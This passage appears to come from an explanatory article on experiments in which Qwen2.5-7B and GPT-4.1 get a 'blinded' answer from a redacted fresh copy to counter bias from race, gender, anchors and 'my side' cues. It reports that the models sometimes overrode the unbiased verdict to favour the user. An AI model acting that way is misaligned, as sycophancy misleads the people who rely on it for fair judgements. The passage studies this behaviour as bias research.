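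To find out what the models would do with a proper blinded answer, the researchers supplied one. They wrote conversations in which the model had already sent a correctly redacted prompt and received either "yes" or "no". They then measured the model's final answer after each reply and combined the two:

P(final yes) = P(copy says yes) × P(final yes after "yes") + P(copy says no) × P(final yes after "no")

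Suppose the copy says "yes" 70% of the time. If the model agrees with a "yes" 95% of the time and overrides a "no" 10% of the time, the final chance of "yes" is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 69.5%, close to the copy's 70%.

The experiment showed that both models mostly deferred to the copy. Under all three instructions, their answers were closer to the blinded ones than they had been with no correction, and the differences between groups were no longer statistically reliable. Some of this improvement is built into the calculation, because a model that always repeats the copy's reply gets the blinded probabilities exactly.

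Instead of having the original model decide again, a program could send the redacted prompt to a fresh copy and use the copy's answer directly, much as a grading prompt can omit an earlier score so that the judge doesn't see it. The result would then always match the blinded answer. Letting the original model make the final decision makes sense if it might have a good reason to disagree with the copy, for instance because the redaction removed a necessary fact. It also leaves a record of the prompt the model sent and the copy's answer, so anyone can check whether the final decision differs.

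In the disputes, that record showed a remaining bias. The researchers replaced "my side" and "their side" with labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q" and gave the models the copy's verdict. Qwen accepted it 85% of the time and GPT-4.1 79%. GPT-4.1 accepted 83% of verdicts that favoured the user but 76% of those that did not. For Qwen the figures were 94% and 89%. Both are above its overall rate of 85%, which is possible only if the averages cover different conditions. Sycophancy was much weaker than with instructions alone but remained statistically reliable under every instruction.

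Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes "knowingly" sycophantic, because they favoured the user despite having an unbiased answer. The behaviour could also be explained by the label "my side", which was still in the conversation when the model made its final choice and could have affected that choice in the same way as before. The overrides do show that supplying a control answer is less reliable than removing the cue, since a cue left in the prompt can still influence the model's choice.

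Without prompting, the models again used the tool poorly. Qwen almost never called the copy about a dispute. GPT-4.1 did so in roughly 20% to 70% of cases, most often when it had received no instruction about bias, but it often sent too little information for a useful verdict. A developer who wants blinded answers would do better to build the second call into the software than to rely on the model to make it.

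### Limits of a blinded answer

The experiments cover Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1, which were no longer among the strongest models by late 2026, and both gave one-word answers without written reasoning. More capable models may write better redactions. They may also override the copy more or less often, but we can't infer which from these two models.

Race, gender and the user's identity also differ from a numeric anchor. Models receive a great deal of training about discrimination, so an instruction that mentions race may bring out responses that an instruction to ignore a dice roll would not. There is less evidence on anchors, but it suggests similar problems. Warnings failed on GPT-4o's forecasts and GPT-4.1's grades, and debiasing prompts moved some judgements away from their control answers. A fresh run without the number would remove its influence, but none of these studies tested whether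 a model that had seen the anchor would accept the fresh run's estimate.

A blinded answer, like any control answer, can vary between identical requests, so one call is not enough. GPT-4.1's probabilities varied so much that the researchers averaged 50 calls for each prompt.

The blinded answer can also be wrong, for instance because of another bias that the redaction did not address. The blinded prompts use "they" for one person, and even this neutral wording could lead a model to infer that the person is non-binary, a category that the original DiscrimEval scenarios included. Removing an explicit label may also leave other clues, such as a name or a women's college. Christian and Mazor used only scenarios that stated race and gender directly.

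Some cues contain facts needed for the decision. The original scenarios also varied people's ages, but the researchers dropped age because they could not separate unfair discrimination from legitimate or legally required distinctions. The US armed forces have age limits, for example, so a copy that is not given an applicant's age cannot properly decide whether to accept them. The researchers left out Native American applicants partly because some scenarios concerned immigration, where a treaty gives Native Americans options that other applicants lack. Similarly, if a user wants advice on a dispute rather than a verdict, the prompt has to identify which party the model is advising.

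When a cue cannot be deleted, a second run can replace it. Karvonen and colleagues found that Gemma-3-27B misstated the output of a short program in 26 of 30 answers when the program's two inputs were named "max" and "min". Those names suggested a range that the arithmetic did not produce. Because the inputs needed names, the researchers changed them to "a" and "b", and the error appeared in 1 of 30 answers. Software could similarly run male and female versions of a gendered application and average the results, which would keep the sentences natural and treat male and female applicants alike.

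Replacement works less well for a number that is partly informative, such as a house's listing price. The right valuation may lie between the one the model gives with the price and the one it gives without it. Where it lies depends on how well listing prices predict sale prices in that market, which has to be estimated from sales data because the two runs don't show it.
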